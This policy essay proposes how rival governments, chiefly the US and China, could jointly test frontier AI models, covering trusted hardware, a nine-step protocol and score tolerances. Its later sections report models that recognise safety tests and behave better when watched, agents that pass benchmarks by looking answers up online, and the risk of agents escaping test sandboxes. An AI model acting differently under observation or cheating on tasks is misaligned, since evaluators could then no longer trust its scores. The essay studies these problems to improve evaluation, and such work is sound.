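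NIST is building such a service. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which it calls a "neutral 3rd party" for testing models on data that their developers can't see. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), anyone who accepts the rules may take part, and NIST will publish each model's scores with margins of error. The programme began with three tests and one model's results. The first subjects are quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*, so the programme doesn't yet cover the security questions that governments argue about. NIST may well be neutral between two American companies, but a Chinese developer of a closed model would have to submit it to an agency of the US Commerce Department.

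CAISI is also interested in enclaves and has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, which NIST announced on 27 March in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The two plan to use OpenMined's software to run evaluations when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement doesn't mention tests with foreign governments, and in early December NIST's news about the centre included no results from the agreement.

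### Whose chip

None of these AI pilots involved rival nations, as the participants came from the United States, Britain and Singapore. A similar test with a Chinese institute is unlikely for now because American companies restrict Chinese users. AVNG did involve rival nations, but only as a demonstration.

The hardware would be the hardest part to agree on. The 2024 pilot used processors from AMD and NVIDIA and attestation services from NVIDIA and Microsoft, all American companies. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run the attestation service, but others would still have to trust the operator, and the signing key is inside the chip no matter who runs the service. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether an American agency could obtain such a key and sign a false score. NIST itself warns that maliciously modified hardware can bypass software and cryptographic protections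 and be difficult to detect.

Inspecting the chip would help less than inspecting AVNG did. The Russian engineers used simple modules with known functions so that the Americans could understand them, whereas a modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors. The two sides could buy a batch of chips, choose one at random for the test and take others apart. That might reveal tampering with individual chips, but not a weakness the manufacturer had designed into all of them. Even after inspections of Huawei's telecoms equipment in Britain, the oversight board said it could "only provide limited assurance" about the long-term risks, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

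One compromise would be to run the test twice, on an American chip and a Chinese one. The score would be more believable, because a false result would go unnoticed only if both machines gave the same wrong answer. However, the risk of a leak would increase, because one rigged machine is enough to reveal the secrets. Anthropic is unlikely to put its best model on a Chinese processor, however good the encryption.

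Chinese open-weight models avoid half of this difficulty, since their weights are already public. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on PortBench in an enclave and publish a signed statement linking the score to the downloadable weights and to a hash of the questions. Z.ai would still have to trust an American chip and would not know whether the questions were fair. But it would have better evidence than CAISI's word that its model produced the score on a test CAISI had fixed in advance, and CAISI would not have to reveal any questions.

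## What a test protocol between rival states would need

Each of the arms-control cases solved part of the problem, as did the allied AI institutes when they exchanged logs, but none of the cases is a complete template for AI testing. Rivals could combine these practices in nine steps, and the order matters. For example, the laboratories should freeze the model before they exchange any tasks, so that the developer can't train it on them.

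1. Agree on the question. "How far behind is China?" is a bad question for a joint test, because the answer depends on how much hacking counts against mathematics. The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro was largely about such weights. "What share of these tasks does this model complete on this budget?" has an answer that both sides could accept.

2. Fix the model version. Each laboratory checks the hash of its copy and records how it compressed and hosted the model. Otherwise the two may test different things without knowing it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one CAISI report and 24% in the next, and outsiders still can't tell why.

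3. Choose the tasks. Each side writes half, and the public and the developers see some of them only after the test. This prevents one government from choosing all the subjects, as CAISI did. The laboratories should also publish the scores on each half separately, since nobody could blame American task-writers for an American lead on the Chinese half. Both laboratories need the hidden tasks in order to run them, so these tasks are good for only one round.

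4. Register the settings and the analysis. The two sides write down the prompts, scaffold, budget, number of runs, scoring rule and permitted reasons for excluding a task, and publish a hash of the document. Prompts alone produced a gap of nine points between allied teams testing the same Llama model. Identical prompts can also favour one model, so each model could run twice, once with common settings and once with settings chosen by its own side within the same budget.

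5. Calibrate on models that both can run, preferably one from each country, such as gpt-oss and GLM-5.2. If the laboratories disagree about these, they find the fault before they test anything contested. Washington and Moscow argued about Soviet yields for more than a decade before they measured an explosion together. This is also the time to remove broken tasks, because nobody yet knows the scores that matter.

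6. Test in parallel in at least two countries. Each laboratory deposits its results before it sees the other's, so it can't adjust them to match. As with the OPCW's split samples, a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. A third, perhaps in Singapore, could break ties.

7. Compare the scores, using a tolerance set in step 4. In 1988 American officials allowed for measurement error in their own test but not in Soviet ones. A tolerance fixed in advance would have applied to both.

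8. Settle disagreements. If the scores differ by more than the tolerance, both laboratories open their logs, look for the cause and rerun the affected tasks. If they can't find it by an agreed deadline, they report both scores. After the Salisbury poisoning, chemists outside the OPCW had no logs to check when Russia and the organisation disagreed about BZ.

9. Publish on a date set in advance, whatever the results, and for both countries' models. This would prevent a repeat of Washington's secrecy over the 1988 Soviet yield, or of the reported pause in CAISI's reports.

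### How large a difference is suspicious

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same model. Each draws 300 tasks at random from a large common pool, and the model solves about half of them. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The difference between the two scores has a standard error √2 times that of either score, about 4.1 points. If neither laboratory makes a mistake, the scores will be within 8 points (1.96 standard errors) of each other 95% of the time. Scores of 47% and 53% would therefore need no explanation, but 44% and 56% should trigger a joint inspection.

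An eight-point tolerance is so wide that Singapore's faulty mathematics score, which was six points too low, would have fallen within it. The laboratories can make the tolerance much narrower by running the same 300 tasks, so that neither draws an easier set by chance. The remaining chance variation comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Suppose the model always solves 100 of the 300 tasks, never solves another 100, and solves the last 100 half the time. Only those last 100 tasks can make the laboratories' scores differ by chance. The table shows the resulting tolerances and how often each design would detect a fault that lowers one laboratory's score by 5 points.

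| Design | Tolerance (points) | Chance of catching a 5-point fault |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one run each | 8.0 | 23% |
| Different tasks, five runs each | 6.9 | 30% |
| Same tasks, one run each | 4.6 | 56% |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 2.1 | over 99% |

Running each task five times helps little if the two laboratories use different tasks, because extra runs don't make a hard task easier. Identical tasks also help inspectors locate faults, since if one laboratory keeps failing a task that the other always solves, the fault is probably in the set-up for that task.

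A 95% tolerance gives a false alarm once in 20 comparisons on average, so a round of ten independent comparisons would produce at least one about 40% of the time. The laboratories should therefore widen the tolerances when they compare many scores. For ten comparisons, the tightest tolerance in the table would rise from 2.1 to about 3.0 points.

The same calculation can't show the public which country's model is better. CAISI and another NIST laboratory addressed this problem in a February 2026 report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in one test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Laboratories checking each other's work need benchmark accuracy, while officials making claims about a model's ability usually need generalized accuracy.

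In the example, one laboratory's score after five runs has a margin of error of about 1.5 points as a measure of benchmark accuracy, but 4.8 points as a measure of generalized accuracy. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. An American official could say that the American model did better on these tasks, a Chinese official could reply that the test doesn't show it is better at such tasks in general, and both would be right. Registering the intended measure in step 4 would prevent that argument.

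The benefit of identical tasks depends on the benchmark. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average: word problems about small tables, and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than a logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Identical tasks would therefore help more with the table questions, and repeated runs would help more with the logic questions.

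NIST also recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which resembles the exam-scoring method that CAISI used on V4 Pro. Evaluators could use it during calibration to find questions that may be faulty, but it relies on more assumptions, only some of which they can check. Rivals would do better to publish the plain average as their official result, with the model-based estimate beside it, because anyone with the task results can recalculate the average.

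Even a very close match between two laboratories' scores shows only that they ran the same test in the same way. If the tasks measure hacking ability poorly, both scores will be misleading.

### What one government can do alone

Much of this needs no agreement between the states. CAISI could publish the full settings, transcripts and task-by-task results for its public benchmarks. It could replace PortBench at regular intervals and release the retired version, so that Z.ai could see the tasks on which GLM-5.2 did badly. It could also publish a hash of its list of benchmarks before each evaluation.

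CAISI could also give American models every test it gives Chinese ones and report the results in the same form. It already does this for capability, but it doesn't test American models for American political bias or publish separate reports on their weaknesses. It already has the access it needs for these tests, because it gets American models with few or no guardrails. TRAINS, a US government group that tests AI for national security risks, had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Publishing the benchmarks' names would be an easy first step.

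CAISI's own guidance could set the standard for such reports. CAISI invited comments on its draft until 31 March 2026. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton researchers, argued that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and that evaluators should make reliability a goal in its own right. Measuring reliability would also suit a rival's needs. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves every task half the time get the same average, but they behave very differently in use, and the second is much harder for another laboratory to check with a single run.

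China could take equally easy steps. CAICT could name the models behind its risk ratings. The Shanghai laboratory could explain how it connected to Claude and run a full set of tests on gpt-oss.

Openness can help criminals, who can learn from transcripts of successful attacks, and it creates work for evaluators, who must build a new test for each one they retire. It also achieves only so much when each government acts alone. CAISI can let Chinese scientists check its calculations, but it can't give them confidence in tasks that only Americans chose. Nor can China obtain unfiltered American models by publishing more of its own results. Shared hidden tasks, access to closed models, joint inspections and simultaneous publication all require an agreement between the two governments.

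### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, with little success. The Americans concentrated on misuse, including by China, and the Chinese on US restrictions against their industry. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials and that the meeting did not seriously address the risks of frontier AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

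Unofficial contacts lasted longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes this only as research cooperation, since the governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement.

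Official talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). At their Washington summit later that week, the presidents agreed to set up the notification channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to continue the dialogue in November.

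The channel is for incidents, and its basic terms are unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A commentator in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says the main disagreement is over who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China insists on reciprocity so that the United States can't decide alone. Joint tests could help because a threshold such as "completes this simulated attack in half its attempts" means the same thing to both governments.

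Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place, or that the two had discussed testing each other's models. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

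### Who supports shared testing

The most developed American proposal avoids negotiation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, suggests "parallel" action, in which each country tests and restrains AI for its own reasons and shares what it learns. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the idea and proposes that both sides exchange evaluations and safety techniques without requiring concessions in return. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

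Parallel action is the easiest way to begin, and it suits steps that each government can take alone. But it would leave most disagreements about scores unresolved. Concordia and CAISI already publish their evaluations in parallel, but their Cybench results differ by more than 30 points with no explanation. To resolve such differences, the governments would at least have to agree to run the same model on the same set of tasks.

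The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants a working group in which the two countries explain how they use testing and restrictions to control the pace of frontier AI. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) argues that the incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, supports evaluating risks jointly without adopting common laws. It argues that after a major accident, other countries might each demand their own tests, which would slow down both American and Chinese companies.

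Support for talks is broader than support for joint tests. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help the case for talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be wary of sharing logs. *China US launch AI dialogue* recounts that the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying has urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. Neither appears to have proposed a joint test.

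James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, is the clearest sceptic. Asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he said, "The short answer is no." He argued that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, and he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. His objection is strong against a treaty that limits AI, but weaker against joint testing, which would not restrict either side's AI and would produce some of the missing data.

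Another American worry is that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that neither side has much reason to bargain if both expect to benefit. The easiest way to protect testing from such demands is to start with open models and public tasks, which neither government can withhold.

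The American and Chinese governments would have trouble deciding who should run the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the people who know how to evaluate models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the skill. It lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from CAISI to the State Department, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or the diplomacy. The trade officials who led the September talks could approve a joint test, but CAISI and a Chinese laboratory would have to design it.

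Mutual testing is difficult to arrange even within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude a deal, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Beijing and Washington are therefore unlikely to reach one quickly.

### What a rival could learn from the tests

A shared test could make the other side more dangerous, since logs of successful attacks also show how to carry them out. Even harmless tasks reveal useful techniques, because any developer can use a prompt or scaffold that improves a model's performance.

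This is a good reason to leave biological weapons out of the early rounds, but a weaker reason to leave out hacking altogether. Two governments could compare their methods on public benchmarks such as CTF-Archive and ExploitBench and reveal little, if they accepted some risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. Secure hardware might later let them use private tasks, if they could agree on which chip to use.

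Some knowledge is worth giving to a rival. At the Brookings event, Sheehan asked how evaluators can build sandboxes (closed environments for testing AI agents) that models can't escape. An agent that escapes from a Chinese test could damage American computers, so the United States gains if Chinese testers know how to contain it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It used a test developed by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional scenario threatening the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near the American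 level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a statement that its scenario was probably fictional.

A comparison between countries' models could mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 80% of tests and the other 60%, they will misbehave in 4% and 8% of tests. The second will look twice as dangerous, although both misbehave equally often in real use. Two laboratories would get the same misleading figures, so steps 6 to 8 would not reveal the problem.

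That is the worst case, and there is evidence that the effect is usually much smaller. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes experiments on models whose written reasoning mentions that they may be in a test. The researchers measured whether altering the reasoning changed behaviour, and also compared unaltered reasoning with and without such remarks. They found very little effect overall, though a few models shifted moderately on particular benchmarks. The models may have settled on an answer before making the remark. The experiments also could not rule out that models recognise tests without mentioning it.

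The laboratories should report how often each model mentions being tested, and run some tasks in both an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If a model behaves much better in the artificial version, a single safety score would hide that problem. Capability scores are less affected by whether a model recognizes a test, unless it deliberately does badly. Any safety score should be read as a measure of how a model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

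### Agents that cheat

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the answers online, as NIST has seen on two public benchmarks. This is common enough that researchers have built a benchmark, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, to measure how often models cheat.

The protocol should require laboratories to read a random sample of the successful attempts even when their scores match, because matching scores can hide cheating. Suppose an agent solves 150 of 300 tasks, 15 of them by looking up the solution online. A laboratory that allows internet access reports 50%, and one that blocks it reports about 45%. With identical tasks and five runs, this difference would trigger an inspection, and inspectors would find the cause in the logs. If both laboratories allow access, however, they will both report 50% and may never check the logs.

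The states also need to define cheating before the test, along with the rules for excluding tasks. Programmers routinely search the web, but a model that does so during a test may find the answer instead of solving the task.

### Results that age within months

A slow protocol would test models that few people still use. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals in early 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but they show how quickly a published comparison can go out of date.

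The first round would cause most of the delay. Once the two laboratories have agreed on settings, tolerances and a way to resolve disputes, they could test a new model by repeating the later steps with fresh tasks and a short calibration. That might take only weeks, although writing hundreds of good tasks each time would be expensive.

A published result should name the model, the test date and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools), because capability scores and rankings may change when better tools let the same model do more. Some other findings last longer. If GLM-5.2 sends a password to an attacker under specified conditions, the copies that people have downloaded will keep doing so under those conditions.

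### A government that rejects the result

No procedure can force a government to accept an unwelcome finding. Russia rejected the OPCW's explanation of the Salisbury samples, and China or the United States could reject a test score in the same way. A government could also take part only while it expects to do well, and withdraw before its first bad result is reported.

The protocol can make it harder for either government to credibly reject the joint finding. Both would have approved the tasks, settings, exclusion rules and tolerance before the test, and each would have results from its own laboratory. A government that rejected the finding would have to say which of these was wrong, and officials in other countries, such as Indonesia or Brazil, could check its claim against the published logs. If its own laboratory had obtained the same score, it would have very little basis for disputing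 the measurement, though it could still dispute what the measurement means.
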